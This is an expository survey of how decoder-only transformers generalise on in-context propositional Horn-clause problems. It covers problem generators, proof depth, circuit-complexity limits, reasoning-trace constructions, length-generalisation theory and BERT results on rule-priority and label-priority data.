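# How well decoder-only transformers generalise on propositional logic problems given in context

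## The task, the model and the kinds of new problem

Propositional logic deals with whole statements, each true or false, and the words that join them ("and", "or", "not", "if … then"). A decoder-only transformer is the type of neural network behind most of today's large language models. It predicts how a given text continues. Researchers test such networks on logic by writing a small problem into the input and asking whether some statement follows from the rest. The laws of logic are the same in every problem, so a network that had learned them should do about as well on unfamiliar problems as on familiar ones. Trained networks often do worse on unfamiliar problems, and how much worse depends a good deal on what makes the problem unfamiliar.

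### Facts, rules and queries

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, set out a problem format that later groups adopted. A predicate, or variable, is a symbol such as A that stands for a statement. A fact declares one predicate true. A rule has the form "if A and B then C", with one or more premises and exactly one conclusion. The query is a single predicate whose truth the solver must decide, and the label is the correct answer. Logicians call such rules definite clauses, the most common kind of Horn clause, and a problem made of them is a Horn problem.

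Solving a problem takes only one kind of inference, modus ponens, which concludes C from A, B and the rule "if A and B then C". Forward chaining applies modus ponens repeatedly. Each round applies every rule whose premises are all known facts and adds the conclusions to the known facts. The process stops when a round adds nothing new.

Here is a small example, which Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, use to show their training format:

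- Rules: if A and B then C; if B then A.
- Fact: B.
- Query: C.

The first round starts with only B on the list. The rule "if B then A" applies, so A joins the list. The other rule does not apply yet, because A was not on the list when the round began. The second round starts with A and B. The rule "if A and B then C" now applies, so C joins the list. The answer is "true".

Replacing "if B then A" with "if C then A" means that A and C can each be derived only from the other, so forward chaining stops with only B known. The changed problem has the same number of facts, rules, premises and predicates as the original, but the opposite answer.

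In these problems, a statement counts as false if the solver cannot prove it. In the changed version, C could be true or false without breaking any rule, so it counts as false.

Forward chaining derives every predicate that follows from the facts and rules, and no others. *5.3 Propositional Definite Clauses*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents*, gives the proof. If forward chaining ever added a predicate that does not follow, there would be a first such predicate. The premises used to derive it would have been on the list already, so they would follow. But the rule is given as true, so the predicate would follow too, which is a contradiction. To show that forward chaining derives every predicate that follows, the proof uses the world in which every predicate on the final list is true and every other predicate is false. Every rule holds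 in that world, because a rule that failed would have its premises on the list and its conclusion off it, and the procedure would not have stopped. Any predicate off the list is therefore false in a world that fits all the facts and rules, so it does not follow from them. In the changed example, B is true in that world and A and C are false.

The procedure uses each rule at most once, and with suitable indexing its running time grows in proportion to the size of the problem.

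Poole and Mackworth (2023) note in their lecture slides that definite clauses cannot express "or" between predicates. General Boolean formulas can, and they also allow "not" and nested brackets. The standard question about such formulas is satisfiability, or SAT, which asks whether any assignment of true and false to the variables makes the whole formula true. SAT is NP-complete, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check can be recast as a SAT problem. A solver may have to try a value, run into a contradiction and back up, which never happens in forward chaining. Zhang and colleagues chose definite clauses to avoid this difficulty, so the general hardness of logic cannot explain a network's failure on a Horn problem.

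### Proof depth

The proof depth of a query is the number of rounds of forward chaining needed to reach it. In the worked example, B has depth 0, A has depth 1 and C has depth 2.

Unprovable queries need a separate definition of depth, and papers define it differently. Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, count the rounds until forward chaining derives nothing new, which gives the changed example a depth of 0. Zhang and colleagues work backwards from the query and measure how far down the possible proofs go before they fail. If a query is at the end of a chain of six rules whose first premise is missing, backward search has to go down the whole chain, while forward chaining may stop at once. The two counts can therefore differ widely, and a "depth 6" result for false queries does not mean quite the same thing in both papers.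 From here on, the depth of an unprovable query is the forward count, except in results from Zhang and colleagues.

### From text to prediction

*Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives a compact mathematical description of the network. The network's input is text represented as a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Commercial language models use fragments of words as tokens. In most of the controlled logic experiments, each predicate name and each structural word, such as "if" or "then", is a single token.

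The network first replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers learned during training. In the main experiments of Lazić and colleagues, this list has 1,024 entries. The network must also represent word order to distinguish "if A then B" from "if B then A". Some designs add a second vector that encodes each token's position, while many newer ones build position into the attention step.

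Attention is the step that moves information between positions. From the current vector at each position the network computes three more: a query, a key and a value. (This "query" has nothing to do with the query of the logic problem; the clash of names is unfortunate but standard.) To update a position whose query is q, the network compares q with the key k of each position it may draw on. For position t,

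weight on t = exp(q·k_t / √d) / Σ_u exp(q·k_u / √d),

where d is the length of the query and key vectors and the sum runs over all the positions available. The weights add up to one, and the result is the average of the value vectors under those weights. Several such attention "heads" work side by side. A small feed-forward network then usually processes each position separately. One round of attention plus feed-forward processing makes a layer, and each layer adds its output to what was there before. Lazić and colleagues use ten layers; Vompa and Tammet go from 2 to 128, often without the feed-forward part.

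To produce a token, the network compares the vector from its last layer with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary, called the token's unembedding, and converts the resulting scores into probabilities. Many models use the same vector for a token's embedding and unembedding. This sharing matters for names that never occur in training, because training can make their vectors so similar that the network can hardly distinguish them.

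A decoder-only model, in the usual sense, masks attention so that each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. In the worked example, the rule "if A and B then C" comes before both the fact B and the rule that yields A. The network cannot access either of them at the positions of the first rule, so nothing it computes there can reflect that C is provable. It has to make the deduction at a later position, at the latest where the answer is due. Vompa and Tammet therefore train some of their models without the mask inside the problem statement, so that all of its tokens can attend to one another, and keep the mask for the output. They also add markers to the embeddings that label each token as a fact, a premise, a conclusion or the query, which reduces the parsing the network has to do compared with ordinary text.

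Zhang and colleagues worked with BERT, an older transformer that has no causal mask and outputs a classification rather than a continuation of the text. Much of the later work starts from their results, but strictly speaking, those results are not about decoder-only models.

Training shows the network many texts and adjusts its numbers so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. In the logic problems, the facts and rules are random, so learning to predict them is of little use, and Lazić and colleagues grade the network only on the tokens after the question. When they graded it on the question too, it performed worse and its written reasoning contained more inventions.

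A problem is "given in context" when the input contains all the information specific to that problem. The network's stored numbers, its weights, may hold a general procedure for deduction, but they hold no information about whether B implies A in a particular problem, because B may imply something else, or nothing, in the next. Zhang and colleagues use adjectives such as "happy" and "complicated" as predicate names and stress that the words carry no meaning. In the 2026 paper *On the Importance of Gating*, Horn clauses also have names, and the input gives the link between each name and its clause. These links may change from one example to the next, so memorising them would not help the network.

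### Direct answers and reasoning traces

There are two ways to get an answer from the model. For a direct answer, the token right after the question must be "yes" or "no", so the network has to complete every round of forward chaining, or whatever it does instead, in one pass through its layers.

The alternative is a reasoning trace, also known as chain of thought. The model writes intermediate steps first, and each token that it writes becomes part of the input for the next one. For the worked example the trace runs, lightly tidied:

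> Facts: B. If B then A. New fact: A. Facts: B, A. If A and B then C. New fact: C. Facts: B, A, C. Answer: yes.

The trace for the changed example is much shorter: "Facts: B. Answer: no."

Researchers produce such traces for training by running forward chaining in ordinary software and recording its steps. The trace stops as soon as the query appears or, if the query is unprovable, once no rule adds anything new, because only then is a "no" answer justified. When several rules apply at once, Vompa and Tammet have the software scan from left to right and take the first.

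Each step of a trace adds one deduction, while a round of forward chaining adds every deduction available. A query of depth 2 may therefore have a trace with ten deductions, if other rules are applied first. In the format above, each step also copies the full list of facts, which grows by one each time, so the length of the trace grows roughly with the square of the number of deductions. Much of the trace is copying, and a model that cannot reliably reproduce names will get this wrong even if its logic is correct.

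### Two ways to generate problems

Training takes hundreds of thousands of problems or more, so software has to generate them. Picking uniformly from all possible problems is useless because nearly all of them would be the same size. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, with a limit of 30 predicates and four rules per predicate, over 99.99% would have exactly 30 predicates and 120 rules, because there are far more ways to build a large problem than a small one. They therefore devised two other procedures.

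Rule-priority, or RP, settles the rules first and finds out the truth afterwards:

1. Pick how many predicates the problem will have, from 5 to 30, and draw their names from a vocabulary of 150.
2. Pick how many facts and rules it will have, with at most four rules per predicate.
3. Fill in each rule at random, with one to three premises and a conclusion that is not among them.
4. Pick the facts and the query at random.
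5. Run forward chaining to find the label.

A miniature RP problem might have predicates P, Q, R and S. Suppose the draw gives the rules "if Q then R", "if P and R then S" and "if S then P", the fact Q and the query S. Forward chaining proves R and then stops, because proving S requires P and proving P requires S. The label, which is determined only at this last step, is "false".

Label-priority, or LP, goes the other way round:

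1. Pick the predicates as before and sort them into levels.
2. Assign "true" or "false" to each predicate at random.
3. Give each predicate above the first level a rule whose premises come from the level just below and have the same truth value as the predicate itself.
4. Add random distractor rules, but reject any that leads from all-true premises to a false conclusion.
5. Declare the true predicates of the first level to be the facts, and pick a query. Its label is already there.

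With the same four predicates, suppose P (true) and Q (false) are on the first level, and R (true) and S (false) are on the second. Step 3 yields "if P then R" and "if Q then S". The distractor "if Q and R then P" is allowed, but "if R then S" must be removed because it would prove S, which is supposed to be false. The only fact is P. A query about R is labelled "true", and a query about S is labelled "false". The labels are always correct because every true predicate can be proved from the facts, and no rule has only true premises and a false conclusion.

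Zhang and colleagues describe both procedures as covering the whole space of problems, but the procedures differ in which problems they produce often. RP problems are tangled, while LP problems have a layered structure with added noise. Zhang and colleagues also made a variant, LP*, by raising the number of alternative proofs. Vompa and Tammet describe their version of LP* as having more cycles among the rules.

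Vompa and Tammet found that the number of randomly generated problems falls exponentially as proof depth rises, even when the numbers of predicates, facts and rules are fixed. Both groups therefore generate far more problems than they need and keep equal numbers at each depth from 0 to 6. This balancing makes the training data unrepresentative of randomly generated problems, but without it the data would contain hardly any problems worth testing.

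### Six kinds of new problem

"Out-of-distribution" covers any test problem from a different source or range than the training problems. The term is too broad to be useful here, because a model may perform well under one kind of change and poorly under another.

| What is new | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The generator | Same sizes and names, but facts and rules fit together in a different way | Train on RP problems, test on LP problems |
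| Proof depth | More rounds of forward chaining | Add "if C then D" and "if D then E" to the worked example and ask about E: depth 4 instead of 2 |
| Variables per problem | More different predicates in one problem | Add rules about F, G and H that have no bearing on C |
| Names | Tokens that never occurred in training | Write an unused token wherever C stood |
| Nesting of formulas | Formulas inside formulas | "If (if B then A) then C" |
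| Logical operators | Connectives that training left out | "A or B"; "not C" |

Testing a model on problems with more variables is different from testing it on new variable names, and failing the first test doesn't show whether it would fail the second. Vompa and Tammet train on problems with up to 30 variables and test on problems with up to 60, but draw all the names from the same vocabulary of 150. The model has seen every name many times in training, but never more than 30 in one problem. Lazić and colleagues keep the problems the same size and replace either the query's name or all the names with tokens from a set of 100 that the model never saw in training.

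A name can also be new only in how it combines familiar tokens, since commercial models split most words and many variable names into several. Lazić and colleagues treat this as a separate problem with its own errors.

Nesting also differs from proof depth, since a Horn problem has no nesting however many rounds its proof takes. Studying richer formulas requires other data, such as PITA, a collection of over 23 million propositional statements written for the proof checker Lean. *Boule or Baguette?* (2026) introduced PITA, which has separate subsets for unrestricted formulas, for formulas whose only connective is "if … then", and for statements whose conclusion uses only "or". These subsets also differ in solution length and in the size of the task space, so a performance gap between two of them need not come from the operators.

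Even within Horn problems, the changes are hard to isolate completely. Proving a query at depth 12 takes at least 13 different predicates, one to start from and a new one each round. Raising the limit from 30 to 60 predicates also raises the average number of rules in an RP problem from 35 to 65, before any balancing by depth. The text gets longer, and the network has to process positions far into the input that may have been rare or absent in training. "Length generalisation", success on problems longer or deeper than those in training, often combines all these changes. Changing the generator at a fixed size gives the cleanest comparison, because the vocabulary, depth range and size limits stay the same.

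### What an accuracy figure can show

The two possible answers are equally common, so guessing gets 50% right, and a score of 60% is only ten percentage points better than guessing. If 70% of the queries were provable, a program that always answered "yes" would score 70%. Lazić and colleagues guard against this by choosing a provable predicate as the query half the time. On their tests of 2,048 problems, pure guessing would usually score within about two percentage points of 50%.

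A dataset with equal numbers of provable and unprovable queries overall can still be unbalanced within some groups of problems. For example, most queries may be provable among problems with many rules, and a network can learn to rely on this statistical pattern instead of deduction.

A model can also reach a correct answer through reasoning that is visibly wrong in its trace. Suppose it handles the worked example by writing "Facts: B. If A and B then C. New fact: C. Answer: yes." The answer is right, but the step is invalid because the model has not yet proved A. Vompa and Tammet call this a hallucinated deduction, as opposed to a missed one, where the model overlooks something provable. Missed deductions can also lead to correct answers. When Lazić and colleagues gave the query an unfamiliar name, their standard model tended to omit the name from its trace or replace it with another, and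 then often answered "no", which counted as correct if the query was unprovable.

Checking the trace line by line catches such cases. When the model answers directly, there is no trace to check, so the evidence has to come from comparing accuracy across the kinds of new problem or from measurements inside the network.

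## What theory says transformers can compute and can learn

A transformer can fail on Horn problems because no setting of its weights solves them, because training does not find the right weights, or because the weights that training finds only work up to the lengths in the training data. Theorists have studied these possibilities separately, and we can conclude little about the others from a proof about one. Proofs about what some setting of the weights can do apply directly to logic, but most proofs about learning concern simpler tasks, and applying them to logic requires an extra argument.

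### Direct answers and the class TC0

Each round of forward chaining needs the results of the previous round, but a network with a fixed number of layers can only perform a fixed number of sequential steps. It could still solve every Horn problem if another method replaced many rounds with a few parallel steps.

Complexity theorists doubt that such a method exists, because Horn problems are P-complete. P is the class of yes/no problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. Calling Horn problems P-complete means that they belong to P and that a very simple procedure turns any other problem in P into a Horn problem.

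The procedure goes through circuits. For inputs of a given length, a program that runs in polynomial time corresponds to a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates of polynomial size. Give every wire w in that circuit two predicates, "w is on" and "w is off". An AND gate with input wires u and v and output wire w then becomes three rules:

- If "u is on" and "v is on" then "w is on".
- If "u is off" then "w is off".
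- If "v is off" then "w is off".

For an OR gate, the output is on if either input is on (two rules with one premise each) and off if both inputs are off (one rule with two premises). A NOT gate needs two rules with one premise each. The facts give the state of each input wire, and the query is "the output wire is on". Forward chaining evaluates the circuit gate by gate and proves the query exactly when the program would answer "yes". A very shallow circuit can translate each gate into rules, so a shallow circuit for all Horn problems would yield shallow circuits for every problem in P.

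"Shallow" here means in the class TC0. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) defines TC0 as the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve, using AND, OR, NOT and threshold gates with any number of inputs. A threshold gate switches on when at least a set number of its inputs are on. Constant depth means that the number of layers stays the same as the input gets longer, though the layers can get wider.

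A transformer that answers directly also has a fixed depth, because a longer input adds positions to each layer but no further layers. Each layer multiplies, adds, exponentiates and divides numbers, which threshold circuits can do in constant depth if the number of bits in each number grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. Several groups, including Merrill and Sabharwal, have proved that such a transformer computes only functions in TC0. If one could answer every Horn problem directly, TC0 would equal P.

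Few theorists expect TC0 to equal P. Huang and colleagues describe an even stronger conjecture as widely held, that TC0 differs from NC1, a class between TC0 and P whose circuits may grow in depth with the logarithm of the input length. That conjecture still seems to be unproven, even after recent AI proofs in complexity theory. In *Open No More*, the complexity theorist Fortnow (2026) listed the main results that OpenAI released in October, including the unique games conjecture and the removal of randomness from logarithmic-space computation, and wrote that none of them brings P versus NP any closer. In November Anthropic and OpenAI proved that VP differs from VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Fortnow's later post on Computational Complexity, *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), explains that this proof gives no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes. Neither post names TC0, but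 TC0 and P are both traditional classes.

The limit also cannot explain by itself why a particular ten-layer network fails at proof depth 7. It concerns Horn problems of every size, but there are only finitely many problems with at most 30 predicates and four rules per predicate. A constant-depth circuit could in principle store all their answers in a table.

How many steps ahead a transformer with a given number of layers can search depends on the rules. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) study path-finding in directed graphs, which consist of nodes joined by one-way arrows. A Horn problem whose rules all have one premise is a path-finding problem in which predicates are nodes, rules are arrows, and a query is provable if a path leads to it from some fact. Ma and Sojoudi prove that a transformer with k layers, for k of at least 3, can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps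 ahead, which is 5 steps with five layers and 129 with ten. Once the network has recorded what lies within r steps of each node, another layer can combine these records and double the radius.

This shortcut is harder to apply to rules with two premises, because combining them can produce longer rules. "If A then B" and "if B then D" combine into "if A then D", which is the same length as each original rule. But if A and B are each the conclusion of a rule with two premises, substituting those premises into "if A and B then C" gives a rule with up to four premises, and the next substitution may give eight.

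### What written steps add

A transformer makes a full pass through its layers for each token of a reasoning trace, so the number of sequential steps grows with the length of the trace. The text serves as memory between passes. For a Horn problem, the network can check in parallel which rules would add a new fact, a computation well within TC0, and a problem with n predicates needs at most n deductions.

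Merrill and Sabharwal (2024) proved that transformers with traces of polynomial length can decide every problem in P, according to the summary by Pan, Ganesh and colleagues in *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (2024). The proof uses an idealised "saturated" attention, which spreads its weight evenly over only the best-matching positions. Li and colleagues (2024) showed the same for the larger class P/poly, which allows a separate circuit for each input length. Their construction stores the circuit in the vectors that encode position and evaluates it in the trace. It needs only two layers, but those vectors must already contain the right circuit.

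Horn problems are in P, so both results cover them. If a model writes long enough traces and still gets Horn problems wrong, the TC0 limit on direct answers does not explain its errors.

### A transformer that solves 3-SAT

Pan and colleagues constructed a decoder-only transformer that decides 3-SAT, an NP-complete form of SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses that must all be true, each joining up to three literals (variables or their negations) with "or". Like many SAT solvers, the transformer deduces what it can, guesses when it can deduce nothing more, and backtracks when a guess leads to a contradiction.

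The worked example of the previous section fits this format, because "if A and B then C" is true exactly when A is false, B is false or C is true. To ask whether C follows, one adds "not C" and looks for a contradiction:

1. not A, or not B, or C
2. not B, or A
3. B
4. not C

The network turns each clause into a vector with one slot for each variable and one for its negation. With the slots in the order A, B, C, not A, not B, not C, clause 1 is (0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0). Another vector marks the literals that are not yet false. When A and B are true and the trace has not yet settled C, this vector is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1). The dot product of the two vectors is the number of literals in the clause that could still be true. Here it is 1, so the remaining literal, C, must be true. A count of 0 would mean a contradiction.

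An attention head can do this for all clauses at once. If its scores fall as the count rises, it puts nearly all its weight on the clauses with the lowest count. When the lowest count is 1, the head returns an average of the clauses that have one literal left. A feed-forward network then extracts those literals and drops any that already have a value.

A trace for the example could write B, A and C in turn. Clause 4 then has a count of 0 and there is no guess to undo, so the network outputs "UNSAT", which means C follows. This is forward chaining in another notation, which is always enough for provable queries in Horn problems.

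Other formulas need guesses. For example, neither of the clauses "P or Q" and "P or not Q" forces a value on its own. If the network guesses that P is false, "P or Q" forces Q to be true, which leaves "P or not Q" with no literal that could be true. The network then writes a backtracking token and changes P to true, which satisfies both clauses.

For formulas with up to p variables, the network has seven layers with five attention heads each, vectors of length proportional to p, and on the order of p² weights. It writes at most p·2^(p+1) tokens. This bound doesn't depend on the number of clauses, because one pass handles them all. Pan and colleagues also wrote a tool that computes the weights from a program, without training, and ran the resulting network on 51 sets of 2,000 random formulas with 4 to 20 variables. It got every formula right. The worst-case bound for 20 variables is about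 42 million tokens, but all the traces stayed below 8p·2^(0.08p) tokens, which is about 485 for 20 variables.

The size of the network depends on the number of variables because a single vector has to hold the status of all of them. A network with slots for 20 variables has nowhere to put a 21st, so each p needs its own network. Softmax attention, the standard kind, adds a further restriction because it never gives a position exactly zero weight. If the right clause beats each of c other clauses by a score margin of g, its share of the attention is

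1 / (1 + c·exp(−g)),

which shrinks as c grows. Larger formulas therefore need larger weights to keep the errors small.

Pan and colleagues connect this to their experiments, in which ordinary transformers trained on such traces did badly on formulas with more variables than in training. The connection is suggestive at most, because their proof shows that one design needs a bigger network for more variables but leaves open whether other designs do. For Horn problems, Merrill and Sabharwal's result gives a single network that works for all sizes, but it assumes idealised attention, and the trace may have to spell out every step of the computation.

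The exponential worst case also comes more from the design than from 3-SAT. Pan and colleagues derive it from NP-hardness, but NP-hardness only rules out traces of polynomial length, and only if P differs from NP. The claim that 3-SAT needs exponential time was a separate conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. OpenAI announced a proof in October 2026 that this conjecture is false, as Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. A trace that followed a faster algorithm could therefore be shorter than exponential, though backtracking search of this type still takes exponentially many steps on some formulas. P ≠ NP remains unproved, and the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put the chance that it is true at 96%.

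### Traces that have to work at new lengths

All of these constructions show that suitable weights exist. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) ask which traces a transformer can learn from short examples and still produce correctly at greater lengths. Under common assumptions, requiring this generalisation removes the extra power that traces provide.

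C-RASP is a small programming language whose programs count how often something has occurred so far in a text and compare the counts. For example, a C-RASP program can check that a string of brackets is balanced and never more than four deep: the opening brackets must exceed the closing ones by 0 to 4 at every point, and the two counts must be equal at the end. Xinting Huang and others proved in 2025 that an idealised learner generalises to longer inputs on any task that has a C-RASP program. This learner sees every example up to some length and prefers simple networks among those that fit them all perfectly. Once the training length is large enough, it learns the general rule. In experiments with real training, transformers tend to fail at longer lengths on tasks that have no C-RASP program.

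C-RASP programs can write traces too. To find out whether 1101 has an odd number of ones, a program can alternate between "even" and "odd" until it has written one more token than there are ones. It writes "even, odd, even, odd", and the last token is the answer.

Kraus and colleagues prove that if a C-RASP program can write the trace for a yes/no problem, that problem is in TC0, so a shallow circuit could solve it without a trace. For a problem outside TC0, they show that one can choose test lengths, as a function of the training length, at which the idealised learner fails for infinitely many training lengths. The proof assumes a fixed, finite set of tokens and a model with either no position encoding or one vector per position. They expect the same failure with rotary encodings, which are common in current language models, because C-RASP can describe those as well.

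The theorem is general, and Kraus and colleagues do not discuss Horn problems. It covers them because they are P-complete, but only when the number of predicates can grow without limit. If the set of tokens stays fixed, names then have to consist of several tokens, and no trace format for Horn problems comes with a guarantee unless TC0 equals P. The theorem does not cover the form that most experiments use, where the number of predicates is fixed. With 150 single-token names and at most three premises per rule, there are only about 83 million different rules. However long the text gets, there are finitely many different problems and no proof is deeper than 149, so the task is in TC0.

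#### Copying and finding the last entry

Kraus and colleagues identify two obstacles to generalisation. Both appear in the trace for the worked example, where the list of facts grows from "B" to "B, A" to "B, A, C".

One obstacle is repeated copying. To write the last list, the network has to copy "B, A" from the previous list and add C. After writing B, it has to find the token that followed B in that list. But B occurs throughout the text, followed in different places by "then", a full stop or a comma, so the name alone does not identify the right occurrence. The network has to use position, and the distance back to the right place changes as the list grows. It may learn every distance that occurs in training and still have no rule for longer ones.

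The other obstacle is finding the last occurrence of something. By the end, the trace contains three lists of facts, and only the last is complete. This matters little in a Horn problem, because facts are never removed, so A is proved if it is on any of the lists. It would matter if the trace kept a status for each predicate, with "A: open" near the start and "A: proved" further on. Both entries would match a search for A, and the network would have to pick the later one. This problem comes up constantly in traces with backtracking, where the same variable may be false, then true, then false again.

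Kraus and colleagues avoid both obstacles by changing the format. They give each position in the input its own marker, called a signpost. The fact list would become something like "1 B, 2 A, 3 C", and the network could search for signpost 2 instead of measuring a distance. They also have the trace record changes of value, such as "A: from open to proved". The network can then find the current value by counting the changes in each direction instead of searching for the latest entry.

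The TC0 limit no longer applies when the model uses this format and the supply of signposts grows with the problem. Kraus and colleagues prove that the traces can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and that the idealised learner generalises to longer traces. The length of the trace is proportional to the machine's running time plus the length of the input. A real model has a finite vocabulary, but its input also has a maximum length N, and N/2 signposts are enough to number the places in it. Training has to include all of these signposts, so Kraus and colleagues start the numbering at a random point in each example.

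They tested the idea by training small models, with six layers and 25 million weights, on three tasks: parity, as in the 1101 example; evaluating formulas without variables, such as "(true and false) or true"; and tracking the order of five objects through a series of rearrangements. Training stopped at length 30 and the tests went up to 60. Models trained on ordinary traces did not generalise on any of the tasks. With recorded changes, they solved parity up to length 60. Signposts clearly helped on the formulas. On the rearrangements, signposts worked up to about 1.7 times the training length, and recording changes as well improved the results further. These results come from the best three runs for each format, so they show what is achievable more than what is typical. Only the formulas are a logic problem, and they involve no rules or queries.

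#### Checking a proof

Checking a finished proof is easier than finding one, and the theoretical results for checking are more encouraging. In *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026) study whether a transformer can verify that a sequence of actions leads from a starting state to a goal. Each action has preconditions and effects. If actions only add facts, a statement is true when it was true at the start or at least one earlier action added it, so checking it only requires counting. They prove that in this case the idealised learner generalises to longer plans, even when those plans involve more objects than any plan in training. If actions can also delete facts, the checker may need to find the last action that affected a statement, and the guarantee can fail.

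Horn deductions only add facts. Each step can be described as an action, "derive z from x and y". The action requires that the problem contains this rule and that x and y are proved, and its only effect is that z is proved. Sarrof and colleagues do not describe Horn deduction this way, but with this description their theorem implies that a transformer can in principle learn to check Horn proofs longer than any it has seen. This is compatible with the TC0 limit, because a checker can examine all the steps of a written proof in parallel.

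### How long the training examples have to be

The guarantees for the idealised learner hold once the training examples are long enough, but *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that no algorithm can calculate the required length in general.

Two programs may agree on all short strings and differ on a long one, and to learn the right program, the learner needs at least one string on which they differ. Yang and colleagues construct cases where that string is extremely long by encoding equations in whole numbers, such as x·y = z. For any such equation, they build a C-RASP program that accepts a string only if the counts of its different letters solve the equation, and that accepts at least one string for every solution. If the equation has no solution, the program rejects everything. If it has one, telling the program apart from one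 that always rejects takes a string at least as long as the smallest solution. No computable limit on that length exists, because it would give a method for deciding whether any such equation has a solution, and mathematicians have known since 1970 that there is no such method. The result already holds for C-RASP programs of depth two, where one count can depend on another, and for transformers with two layers.

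Transformers that store all their numbers with fixed precision, as real ones do, are less powerful. Yang and colleagues prove that, for these transformers, strings of length exponential in the size of the program are enough, and that the worst case needs at least one string that long.

Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, bring in the number of examples as well. They consider fixed-precision transformers without position encodings, trained on N random strings of up to K tokens from an alphabet of s symbols. With high probability, the error rate on strings of any greater length is at most

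B / (N·a),

where B depends on the model and the required confidence, and a is the probability of at least C successes in K tries that each succeed with probability 1/s. The threshold C depends on the model and the task. For K below C, a is zero and nothing is guaranteed. With two symbols and C = 10, strings of length 10 give a = 1/1,024, while strings of length 20 give a of about 0.59. Doubling the length of the examples is then worth as much as multiplying their number by 600.

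Both groups study formal languages (sets of strings that satisfy some rule), and the random strings in Henry and colleagues' main theorem do not resemble Horn problems. The bounds also cover the worst possible program, whereas a program for forward chaining might need only short examples. At most, the results suggest that a few deep logic problems in the training data may help more than many additional shallow ones.

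### What gradient descent provably finds

The idealised learner is assumed to fit its examples perfectly. Actual training changes the weights in small steps, by gradient descent, and it is harder to prove where those steps lead. Huang and colleagues give such a proof for state tracking, where a series of actions changes a state and the model has to name the final state. For the small problem "b = +a, c = −b, a = −1", the trace works out a = −1, then b = −1, then c = +1.

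They prove that gradient descent teaches a one-layer transformer without position encoding to write such traces. How far it generalises to longer problems depends on the type of action. If a dial with six positions goes from 2 to 5, only one turn can have done it. For actions of this type, training on problems of a constant length is enough for the model to solve problems of length up to d^c, where d is the greatest length in the set-up and c is a constant between 0 and 1. When the actions are rearrangements of several objects, many different ones can move an object from place 2 to place 5. Attention has to pick out the latest state and the next action at each step, but with rearrangements some of it goes to other clauses. The model then generalises only to a constant multiple of its training length.

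Further training can extend the length of problems a model can handle. Huang and colleagues have the model write traces for problems twice as long, train it on those traces, and repeat. After a number of rounds proportional to log d, the model handles problems of length d.

Tracking rearrangements of five or more objects is as hard as any problem in NC1, so it lies outside TC0 unless the two classes are equal. In Huang and colleagues' set-up, a model learns to do this at ever greater lengths. Kraus and colleagues reconcile this with the barrier they proved by pointing out that the set-up includes a growing set of names for the individual steps, which their own positive theorem requires.

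State tracking resembles a Horn problem in which every rule has one premise and every predicate has one rule. The model has to find the next link in a chain, but it never has to choose between rules or show that a query is unprovable.

Ma and Sojoudi's graph search includes both of those. Depth-first search follows one arrow after another, backs up at dead ends, and stops when it finds the target or has tried everything. They prove that a two-layer transformer can learn to write the trace of such a search from carefully designed training data that treats all nodes alike, and that it then works on graphs it has not seen. The length of the network's vectors grows with the number of nodes, so the proof does not cover graphs with more nodes than those vectors can represent, the same restriction as in the 3-SAT construction. In logical terms, the result covers rules with one premise. Neither of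 these proofs about gradient descent covers rules with two premises, which make Horn problems P-complete.

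## Tests on problems of the same size from a different generator

Changing the generator while keeping problem size fixed tests whether a network has learned deduction or only patterns specific to one generator's problems. Zhang and colleagues (2022) ran this test on BERT, and the idea of statistical shortcuts in these problems comes from their experiments. Their results may not carry over to decoder-only models, because BERT has no causal mask. In *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders*, Roy, M and colleagues (2025) trained both types of model on similar problems and tested them on proofs of up to depth 11 with names made of random characters. BERT-base got 61% right, and the decoder-only Qwen3-1.7B got 53%.

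### BERT on two generators

Zhang and colleagues generated 560,000 problems with rule-priority (RP) and 560,000 with label-priority (LP). Each set had 80,000 problems at each proof depth from 0 to 6, with at most 30 predicates and 120 rules per problem. They trained one copy of the 12-layer BERT-base on each set and tested each copy on held-out problems from both generators. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at each depth.

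| Proof depth | Trained on RP, tested on RP | Trained on RP, tested on LP | Trained on LP, tested on RP | Trained on LP, tested on LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 97.3 | 100.0 |
| 1 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 66.9 | 100.0 |
| 2 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 53.0 | 99.9 |
| 3 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 54.2 | 99.9 |
| 4 | 98.3 | 90.4 | 59.5 | 99.7 |
| 5 | 97.5 | 75.0 | 65.6 | 99.7 |
| 6 | 95.5 | 57.3 | 69.2 | 99.0 |

Each network does very well on problems from its own generator. The RP-trained network also solves nearly all LP problems up to depth 2, but at depth 6 it does little better than guessing. The LP-trained network fails on RP problems even at depth 1, and its accuracy rises again from depth 2 to depth 6. A network that ran forward chaining with occasional errors would do worse as proofs got deeper, so the LP-trained network must reach many of its answers some other way.

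A third copy, trained on a mixture of RP and LP, still lost accuracy on problems from a different generator. It scored at least 95.6% at every depth on new problems from the mixture, but on LP*, the variant of LP with more alternative proofs, it scored 80.3% at depth 3 and about 55% at depths 5 and 6.

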